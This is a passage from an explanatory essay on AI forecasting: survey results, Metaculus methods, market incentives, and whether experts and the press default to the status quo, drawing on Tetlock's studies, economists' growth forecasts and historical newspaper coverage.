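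AI had not clearly completed any of the harder tasks. AI systems had proved more than a dozen new mathematical results, but Cotra's readers doubted that AI could explain one well enough for a leading journal. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied about four successes on the easier list and one on the harder list by December, and the August count was consistent with that. The timing is better evidence for her conclusion, because the successes came months before the December deadline. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, so these successes may overstate its progress on other tasks.

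### Ranges that can't all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems, asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. He asked for the probability of an event in half the questions, and for a range the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer in the other half. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

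Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) compares respondents' ranges with each other, which gives a partial answer to whether they were too narrow without waiting years for the outcomes. On the programming question, no possible outcome fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half the respondents had to be wrong whatever happened. Any of them could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%".

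Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. One such question alone would prove little, because a careful group can disagree about a difficult problem, but a group whose 90% ranges contain the truth at most half the time is overconfident by definition. He saw this overconfidence both in people who expected mass unemployment and in people who thought language models were useless.

The AI Digest respondents did much better. They could add 80% ranges to seven of their forecasts, and about 78% of these ranges contained the outcome. The share was lowest for revenue, at 57.7%. Only a third to two-fifths of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they were probably the ones most comfortable with probabilities. They were also forecasting one year ahead from a stated starting value, which is easier than forecasting 2030.

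### The 2026 edition

The second AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmark scores, company revenue, how much AI speeds up its users' work, and public opinion. Several of its questions also became markets on Manifold, where traders bet play money, so the prices show what a separate crowd expects.

| Quantity | End of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
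| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 (Cotra), about 172 (Manifold) | 167 in September |
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours (Cotra) | at least 16 hours in May |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion (Cotra) | probably above $130 billion |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Cotra's forecast of 169 was close to a pure trend extrapolation, since the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 62% chance of a score of at least 170. At its recent pace, the index would pass Cotra's figure and end the year near the traders' median.

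Revenue has again grown faster than expected. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July. Together these figures exceed Cotra's median with months to go, though they are uncertain and not quite comparable. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI records only its own share of sales through cloud platforms, while Anthropic records the full price. The companies had also expected slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI had budgeted for revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026 and that Anthropic expected it to grow four times or less.

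The survey also asked how quickly the time horizon would double. For each record-setting model, the organisers take the record-setters of the previous 12 months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons, and calculate:

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

The median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months. One trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would be 3.7 months. In May, METR added results for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But it considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, so the question could still resolve without good measurements of the newest models.

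Forecasts of public opinion about AI depend on which poll is used. Cotra expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four points because a recent poll had found a similar margin. But traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which uses YouGov polls, gave an 86% chance that more Americans would see drawbacks than benefits.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

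A survey records each person's view once, while Metaculus lets people update their forecasts until the question closes. It takes each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median. On a question about a date or quantity, each person enters a probability distribution, and Metaculus takes a weighted average of the distributions. The headline date is the median of that average.

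About 1,900 people had forecast the main AGI question by July 2026, but under this formula the newest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight. The community forecast can therefore respond quickly to news even when many earlier forecasters have stopped paying attention, but it can also swing because a few dozen excited people came back to update. Forecasters can usually see the community's current answer before giving their own, so their forecasts aren't independent.

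Some questions attract very small crowds. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) copied AI Digest's revenue question. In February 2025, its seven forecasters had a median of $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. By August it had 13 forecasters and showed $29.9 billion, very close to the outcome of $30.4 billion, but by then forecasters had eight months of news about the companies' revenue.

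Larger crowds don't necessarily forecast more accurately. Open Philanthropy found no correlation between a Metaculus forecast's log score and its number of forecasters, though another analysis, using more questions, found weak evidence that larger crowds do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how Metaculus enters AI systems in competitions against people.

### What Metaculus means by AGI

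In 2020 the Metaculus community expected the first general AI system around 2070. By July 2026 its median forecast was October 2032. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a change from 50 years away to five, counting from 2025, and treat it as part of a general shift towards earlier forecasts.

The date is for a system that passes four tests. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and sound to try to tell it from a person. It must assemble a complicated model car. It must average 90% on MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the 2022 tournaments, with at least 75% in every subject. And it must solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews.

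Apart from the robotics, the Metaculus criteria are much easier to meet than matching people across most cognitive work. A system can pass exams and short programming tests without being able to run a project for a month or learn a job. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition is far more demanding, which explains part of the gap between the panel's date of 2050 and the Metaculus date. The model car task makes the Metaculus criteria harder in one respect, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

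Metaculus has a separate question on "weakly general AI", which requires a single system to pass four easier tests. These are a Turing test modelled on an old chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics sections of an American college entrance exam, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which the system has to learn within 100 hours of play.

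Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, to August 2028, even though AI improved rapidly over that year. The most likely explanation is that nobody has much reason to run the required tests. The Loebner Prize is defunct, and no leading company needs to show that its newest model can play a 1984 video game well under special conditions. Forecasters may think a system could already pass and still give a later date, because they have to predict when somebody will demonstrate that it can.

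### Why long-dated markets are weak evidence

Prices in a betting market are often good forecasts because traders can profit by correcting errors. That incentive weakens when the payout is far away. Suppose a market will pay $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI exists by then, and a trader thinks the chance is 70%. If she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $1 in fourteen years is worth about 50 cents to her today, so a "yes" share is worth 35 cents. A "no" share is worth 15 cents, so she would bet against AGI only if "yes" cost more than 85 cents. Any price between 35 and 85 cents gives her no reason to trade, even though most of those prices are far from her 70% estimate.

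Paying interest on stakes would narrow that range. Play money doesn't remove the problem, because a trader who locks up her balance until 2040 can't use it on questions that close next month. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, but one who gives a careless date for AGI may not find out for years that it was wrong.

Open Philanthropy also found that accuracy on Metaculus didn't depend on how long a question took to resolve after it closed. This is mildly encouraging, but the analysis covered only questions that had already resolved, so it can't show how well the crowd forecasts events decades away.

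### Samotsvety and scored competitions

The forecasting group Samotsvety has a much better-tested record. It won the team contest on CSET-Foretell, a platform that a Georgetown University think tank launched in 2020, and by its own account its score relative to the crowd was about twice as good as the next team's. It won again the following year. The platform later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, has led its all-time leaderboard.

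The group's repeated wins across many questions are hard to attribute to luck. They show that a few amateurs without access to secret information or unreleased AI systems could beat a large field on technology and security questions, most of which closed within a year or two. The group still underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and its 2043 median for AGI is a decade later than the current Metaculus date.

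## Do experts default to the status quo?

Critics of expert forecasts often argue that experts give too little probability to large changes, out of habit and concern for their reputations, and that anyone using their forecasts should therefore adjust them towards more change. In the blog post *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker writes that experts without a historical comparison too often assume nothing is happening until they have "incontrovertible evidence" that something is. He has in mind early 2020, when people wanted proof of a pandemic before they would prepare for one.

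Experts do not generally default to the status quo when they assign probabilities. The largest study of expert forecasts found that political experts predicted too much change. In the 2022 tournament, experts underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated progress in climate technology. The critics have a stronger case on economic growth, where most experts expect rapid AI progress to have only a moderate effect.

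### The political experts who predicted too much

Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions for almost 20 years, starting in 1984. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* puts the number of experts at 284. According to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), they were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they took part anonymously. Gardner and Tetlock count some 28,000 predictions, while the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, counts 82,361. These are probably the same predictions counted in two ways, because the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

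Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives examples of the questions Tetlock asked experts, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Because the middle option often meant "about the same", Tetlock could check whether experts leaned towards change or away from it.

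The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. LeCompte, in a review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Experts made this mistake more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for professionals forecasting outside their field.

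Tetlock also divided the experts by how they thought into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ones and doubt all of them. Foxes were more accurate and more likely to predict the status quo or a modest change. Much of the hedgehogs' poor record came from predicting changes that didn't happen.

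The experts Tetlock studied were overconfident in both directions. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, which seems to support the critics, but more than a quarter of their "sure things" failed to happen. An outcome that an expert called impossible could also have been the status quo, for instance if she was certain that a government would fall and it survived.

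Experts in demand with the media were worse forecasters. LeCompte reports that overconfidence rose with media prominence, and Reason quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary that better-known experts made less reliable guesses. Tetlock described the incentive in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. An expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia, he explained, makes better television than one who thinks the situation is unclear and will probably continue. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, adds that even serious commentators have to predict something viewers couldn't have guessed, although "the odds tend to be with the obvious". The correlation doesn't show whether fame makes experts bolder or boldness makes them famous, but either way the experts the public hears most tend to be too bold.

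Tetlock may have made experts look worse than they are. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* mentions a similar objection from the economist Bryan Caplan. One reason to agree is that a random guesser in the study chose among three sensible options that someone who knew the subject had already picked. Berkeley undergraduates given the same options did worse than the experts.

The study also provides little direct evidence about AI. In politics, "more of the same" usually means that the government survives and the border stays where it is, but for AI capabilities it means continued rapid progress.

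### Base rates and slow updating

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in cases they judge similar. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are two changes of comparable scale in roughly 12,000 years, which implies a chance of about 0.2% for another between 2026 and 2040. On average, the LEAP experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have had an impact at least as great as agriculture's. That is about 150 times the base rate, so these experts are not simply assuming that things will stay as they are.

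Many economists compare AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Those technologies took decades to raise productivity, so economists who make this comparison forecast slow, moderate growth. Someone who thinks AI will replace workers in nearly every job, including research, has no good precedent to use. The economists' comparison could be wrong, but they can give reasons for thinking AI resembles those technologies. In Tetlock's study, experts would have done better if they had relied more on base rates.

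Slow updating is a better-documented fault. Tetlock asked experts how likely certain events were, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how far they should change their minds afterwards. Suppose an economist is 80% sure that AI will affect growth slowly. She thinks a sudden jump in productivity has a 20% chance of happening if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. The jump happens. Her confidence should become

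(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%

which is a fall of 23 points. After a wrong forecast, Tetlock's foxes moved 59% of the prescribed distance and his hedgehogs 19%. If she were a typical fox, she would therefore still be about 67% confident, and a typical hedgehog would be about 76% confident.

Hedgehogs favoured their own theories, whatever those theories predicted. LeCompte reports that when hedgehogs were right, they updated their beliefs by 80% of the prescribed amount, compared with 60% for foxes. This tendency would look like status quo bias in an economist who started out expecting little change, but a forecaster who expected a revolution and saw none would cling to her view in the same way.

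### Why a forecaster might copy the consensus

Experts may also hide what they believe. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. By the same logic, forecasters who care about their reputations can rationally repeat other forecasters' predictions instead of giving their own.

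Suppose Ann publicly forecasts that AI will not change the economy much this decade. Ben forecasts next, and his own analysis points to a large change. Before any analysis, the two outcomes were equally likely. Half of all forecasters are able and half are not, and nobody knows which kind they are. Able forecasters all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. Each of the others does no better than an independent coin toss.

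Employers later see what happened and judge how likely it is that Ben is able. If they take his forecast as his honest opinion, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| | No large change happens | A large change happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Ann | 65% | 46% |
| Ben forecasts a large change | 13% | 53% |

Disagreeing puts a forecaster's reputation at risk because able forecasters see the same evidence. If Ann and Ben disagree, at least one of them isn't able. If they agree and turn out to be wrong, the evidence may have misled two able people, so Ben's reputation suffers little.

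Ann's forecast and Ben's analysis are equally good evidence, so Ben thinks each outcome has a 50% chance. His expected reputation is 56% if he agrees with Ann and 33% if he doesn't. If employers realise that someone in his position would agree whatever he believed, they learn nothing from his agreement and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%. If employers still judge dissent as in the table, Ben would have to be about 92% sure of a large change before forecasting one gave him the better expected reputation.

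A third forecaster now sees two forecasts of little change. If she doesn't realise that Ben copied, she will count one piece of evidence twice and ignore Ben's analysis.

This argument applies equally to forecasts of change. If Ann had forecast a revolution, Ben would have had the same reason to hide evidence against it. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model investors who can't tell how productive a new technology is and learn partly by watching each other invest. They can all invest in a technology that turns out to be unproductive, which produces a boom and then a bust. Similar copying could lead a group in which everyone expects AGI soon to overestimate AI progress.

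Senior people may also have less reason than junior ones to copy others. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model in which fund managers with good reputations pay for their own information, while those with poor reputations follow the herd. If forecasting works the same way, the most established experts should be the freest to dissent.

### Do professional economic forecasters herd?

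Karger and colleagues compared their own survey with nine official and private forecasts of average American growth for 2025–2029, from bodies including the Federal Reserve, the IMF and Goldman Sachs. These forecasters appear to have herded, as eight of the nine forecasts were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

But forecasters can reach similar forecasts without copying each other, because they use the same official statistics and similar models, and they all know that the workforce is ageing. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews several reasons why investors and analysts act alike, including concern for reputation and learning from what others do. A forecaster who learns from a colleague's forecast may improve her own. To detect reputational herding, researchers would need to compare what forecasters publish with what they say privately or anonymously.

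The ninth forecast, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. A president's budget looks more affordable if the economy grows faster, so this office has a reason to forecast faster growth than the others do.

Private forecasters can also gain from standing out. Suppose 50 economists compete for a single prize for the most accurate forecast, and 40 of them give the consensus number. If the consensus has a 60% chance of being closest, each of the 40 has a 1.5% chance of winning. An economist who alone forecasts a boom wins 5% of the time if booms happen 5% of the time. Forecasting a boom therefore gives her a better chance of winning, even though she doesn't expect one. This may partly explain why, in the *Wall Street Journal* survey that Denrell and Fang studied, the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

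Economists' "nearly perfect failure to predict recessions", in Gardner and Tetlock's words, comes partly from asking for a single number, although it seems a clear case of defaulting to the status quo. An economist who gives a recession next year a 20% chance will still publish a central forecast of growth. If she does this every year, she will miss every recession and might still be perfectly calibrated. Medians can hide a belief in transformative AI in the same way. A forecaster who expects 2% growth with a 70% chance and 15% growth with a 30% chance has a median of 2%.

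### Right 99.9% of the time

Scott Alexander gives a more general version of the critics' argument in his Astral Codex Ten essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work." In one example, a security guard stops checking noises at night because they have always been the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do his job equally well. Another example is a futurist who dismisses every new technology and ends up with the best Brier score of anyone, though a rock could replace him too.

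In another of the essay's stories, a queen employs experts to watch a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some look for real but faint warning signs. The others secretly consult a rock with "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. Alexander doesn't calculate the experts' scores, but they are easy to calculate with some invented numbers.

Over 10,000 years there are ten eruptions on average. Suppose the honest experts raise the alarm in 60 of those years, and eight of the alarms come before eruptions. They make 54 mistakes (52 false alarms and two missed eruptions) and are right 99.5% of the time, while the rock is wrong only ten times and right 99.9% of the time. If an evacuation does one unit of harm and an eruption without an evacuation does 1,000, the total harm is 2,060 units when people follow the honest experts and 10,000 when they follow the rock, the same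 as with no experts.

Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helps, but how much it helps depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the honest experts give an eruption a 13.3% chance in alarm years and 0.02% in other years, while the rock cult gives 0.1% every year. All these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The honest experts' Brier score is only about 11% better than the cult's, but their log score is about 46% better. Brier scores can therefore make useful warnings of rare disasters look almost worthless.

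Alexander suggests several reasons why experts might rely on the rock. They may be lazy, or they may find it less embarrassing to miss something nobody else predicted than to raise a false alarm that a rock would have avoided. The queen also promotes people who haven't been wrong recently. With the numbers above, the cult has about a 90% chance of getting through a century without a mistake, compared with about 58% for the honest experts, so after enough promotions all her advisers belong to the cult.

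He is most worried about false confidence. Suppose a person starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen, hears several experts agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. Her odds have risen a hundredfold. That increase would make sense if the experts had their own evidence, but they were using the same rule of thumb as she was, so she should have stayed at 99.9%.

The essay is a good warning against relying on how many experts agree, but its stories assume that the rare event matters far more than the false alarms and that somebody can recognize the signs of it. If the honest experts were guessing, their alarms would cost money and save nobody, and the queen would be right to prefer the rock. Alexander makes this point about fringe theories, advising people who are tempted by them to cherish the rock that says they are wrong.

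Experts who default to the status quo would give the same forecast whatever the evidence, so researchers can test for this by checking whether forecasts change. The LEAP experts have raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since 2025, and surveyed AI researchers now expect human-level machines almost two decades earlier than they did in 2016. Both groups have therefore changed their forecasts, though perhaps too slowly.

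### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

The criticism applies better to the economists in Karger and colleagues' study. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They forecast the American economy overall, and then forecast it assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, which is close to LEAP's, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

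| Group | People | Annual growth, 2025–29 | If AI progress is rapid | Annual growth, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(All the growth figures are medians.)

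A forecast of 2.5% growth is very close to the status quo when compared with the previous five years, when growth averaged 2.4%. But official and private forecasters typically expect growth to slow to about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Compared with those baselines, the economists expect AI or something else to add 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year, which is a lot for a rich country. Their median 90th percentile for 2025–29 was 4.0%, so the typical economist didn't see a large chance of explosive growth in that period.

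The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising. Even if machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth no faster than the postwar boom's average of about 4% a year. Some writers on AI have discussed growth of around 30% a year. The economists do expect a large effect on work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute around 10 million lost jobs to AI.

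The low probability the economists gave the rapid scenario, 14% on average, explains very little of their modest growth forecast. Their medians for 2025–29 were 2.0% growth with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% gives about 2.5%, though averaging medians is only an approximation. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, gives 2.8%. Anyone who thinks the economists are badly wrong about growth therefore has to argue that they are wrong about what highly capable AI would do.

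Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by splitting up the total variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

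Disagreement about the effects of AI was therefore about fifty times as important as disagreement about AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that people disagree about AI progress but mostly agree about its economic effects.

The 0.3% share is small because most of the economists think the scenarios lead to similar growth, not because they agree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if two economists who chose 6.7% and 20% both think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. In a group who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about AI would lead to much larger differences in growth forecasts, and Cunningham could be right about that group.

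The scenarios were also broad. Two people could both assume "rapid" progress but imagine different machines, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because in their written explanations forecasters mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

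In those explanations, economists most often compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are real reasons to expect slower growth, but most of them apply to any new technology. They don't address the possibility that AI replaces the researchers and managers whose slowness caused the earlier delays.

Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have stayed too close to historical data because the survey displayed it prominently beside each question. Hiding the charts from half the participants would be an easy test, although some of them would forecast worse simply because they didn't know the numbers. Concern for reputation is a less likely explanation. The economists earned an hourly rate and could win prizes for good written reasoning, so they had little to gain from matching an official forecast.

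### Bias or bad luck?

Gardner and Tetlock describe *The Economist*'s predictions for 2011, which gave no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, or the killing of Osama bin Laden. Even an unbiased forecaster would probably have given each of these events a very low probability for that year. Some surprising events happen every year because so many are possible.

Only a pattern of errors can separate bias from bad luck, and different faults leave different patterns.

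| Explanation | Pattern over many questions |
|---|---|
| Justified low probabilities | Events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time |
| Status quo bias | Large changes happen more often than forecast, in most subjects |
| Overconfidence | "Impossible" outcomes happen and "certain" ones fail, whether or not they involve change |
| Misjudging one field | Forecasts are too low in that field, but not in others |

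Suppose a group gives a 5% chance to each of 40 unrelated changes. About two should happen. If eight do, the group was almost certainly biased, since luck would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. Four surprises in one field are much weaker evidence, because they may share a cause. Four changes with a 5% chance each would all happen about once in 160,000 times if they were unrelated, but once in twenty if they all depended on a single development, such as language models improving quickly.

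Tetlock's political experts fit the overconfidence row, and they tended to predict too much change. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament fit the last row best, because they erred in opposite directions on AI and climate technology.

Revisions provide another test. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If she expects to raise her estimate next year, she should raise it now. Across many questions, her upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. The surveyed AI researchers' dates have only moved earlier since 2016, but three revisions of a single forecast, by changing groups of people, are weak evidence of this.

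The evidence so far supports shifting experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks upwards, at least if the forecasters still expect slower progress than the recent trend. The same shift would have made past forecasts of political upheavals or clean hydrogen less accurate. For economic growth, there is no record of errors to correct, because no economy has yet had the kind of AI described in the rapid scenario.

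## Does the press default to the status quo?

Reporters seldom forecast AI progress themselves, but they affect what readers expect by choosing whom to quote, which outcomes to treat as serious possibilities and whether to give probabilities. A newspaper could default to the status quo in one of these choices but not the others. For example, every article might quote company heads who promise a revolution, but present them all as salesmen.

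There isn't good evidence that the press generally leans towards predicting little change. British coverage of AI in 2018 relied heavily on companies, which had good reason to promise large changes. The claim better fits some coverage of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). When its first results came out in November 2025, at least two outlets led with the panel's doubts about superintelligence, although its experts expected large changes.

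### Two opposite complaints

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that public and policy conversations often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursue it seriously (quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, 2025). Her complaint is about more than journalism, but a reporter who dismisses AGI in either way has little reason to ask what would happen if the engineers succeeded.

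Other critics think the press takes such claims far too seriously. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, draw attention away from systems already in use. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a "tsunami of media attention" after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they build could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligent AI.

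Both complaints could be right. An outlet can cover a warning extensively without believing it, and the number of articles about a warning doesn't show how likely it is to come true.

Relying on experts doesn't necessarily make coverage more conservative either. In May 2023, many AI experts signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fisher and Severini point out that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded as though all experts held this view, when they disagreed about whether AGI would transform society at all. A newspaper that made the same mistake would be predicting enormous change while deferring to established experts.

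Fisher and Severini also argue that this disagreement depends more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge of AI. They therefore want a broader definition of expertise on the question. Reporters following this advice would presumably interview historians as well as computer scientists.

### Flight in 1903

A *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, is a famous example of a newspaper dismissing a large change. People often cite it as a forecast that a working aeroplane was one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later.

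Two days before the editorial, a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River after launch. The New York Times' *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903) reported the crash on the front page, under a headline that described the airship as a complete failure, which was fair as an account of the test.

The editorial writer went further, using an argument from evolution. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flier, and one with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine. Both machine figures are a thousand times the bird figures. The writer expected machines to take longer mainly because birds want to fly and keep trying, while a machine is passive matter, but this doesn't explain why the factor should be a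 thousand.

The editorial is mocking throughout and includes a joke that the pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere, so the millions of years are probably a joke too. But the writer seriously believed the work was a waste of effort. On 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, another *Times* editorial advised Langley to stop his experiments, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011).

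The *Times* dismissed the judgment of Langley, an eminent scientist, so it wasn't simply deferring to experts. But other eminent scientists agreed with the newspaper. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the Wrights' early flights, gives the example of Simon Newcomb, who argued in a magazine that October that people couldn't fly. Partly because of such arguments, many Americans didn't believe that two bicycle repairmen had flown. The press wasn't unanimous, though. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article from the time, regretted the hostile newspaper comment and praised Langley's attempt.

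People remember the *Times* editorial because it was so wrong. Newspapers presumably also mocked many inventions that did fail, but nobody reprints those articles, so we can't judge from one famous error how often such dismissals were mistaken.

### The perceptron in 1958

Newspapers have also repeated extravagant claims about new machines. In 1958 the *New York Times* ran a short article on the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognise and sort images. According to vtrobotics' *We've been here before* (2024), the article cited a US Navy prediction that the perceptron would lead to machines able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the headline of another *Times* article from July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

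The excitement came from Rosenblatt himself as well as from reporters. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that people were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The article's subtitle said the machine would remember and respond "like the human mind".

The *Times* attributed the prediction to the Navy, but it still told its readers that conscious machines were coming, without giving a date or probability. Machines can now walk, talk, see and write, and modern neural networks descend partly from the perceptron. Without a date in the prediction, it's impossible to say whether the Navy was wrong about those abilities or just early.

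The 1903 and 1958 articles also had different purposes. The first was an editorial whose writer was free to mock a public failure, while the second was a news story about a new machine. News reporters mostly write about events, such as a laboratory or company announcing a machine, and rarely about another year passing without such a machine. This could tilt news coverage towards promises of change even if the reporters are sceptical.

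### What a count of sources can show

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen found such a tilt in British coverage. They used counts and qualitative analysis to examine eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream news outlets. The Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford, published the study.

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles in that study were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that industry provided 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia.

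Companies therefore seem to have influenced what became news more than who commented on it, since two-thirds of the sources came from elsewhere. But the 33% could understate how often readers heard from companies. If the researchers counted each person once, a chief executive quoted in twenty articles would have counted as much as a professor quoted in one. Quoting the same prominent people repeatedly may also make coverage less reliable, since Tetlock found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident.

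Brennen and Nielsen also found that outlets often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value. They regularly asserted that AI would influence many areas of public life, often with little mention of debates about its effects. In a companion analysis, the same team wrote that the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem, which is the opposite of defaulting to the status quo.

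An outlet's politics partly influenced which effects of AI it treated as serious. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

None of these results measures whether the coverage was accurate. Counting sources or rating an article's tone can't show this, since a reporter can quote six independent professors and still turn out to be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to collect the predictions in a sample of articles, record the outcome, date and probability each one gives, and compare them with what happened. Many predictions would be too vague to score.

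Judgments about hype can also look wrong later. In 2018 it was reasonable to criticise reporters for suggesting that AI could solve almost any problem. By 2026 general-purpose models could write software and solve Olympiad mathematics problems, so some enthusiastic articles may have been closer to the truth about AI's capabilities than more careful ones would have been. They could still have been wrong about whether a particular product would improve a hospital or a school.

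The British figures also predate ChatGPT, and coverage may have changed a lot since then. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) reports on a March 2026 Reuters Institute event where participants still saw serious gaps in how journalists explain AI and hold powerful companies to account. This is informed opinion, but it doesn't provide a newer count to compare with the 2018 one.

### How outlets reported the expert panel

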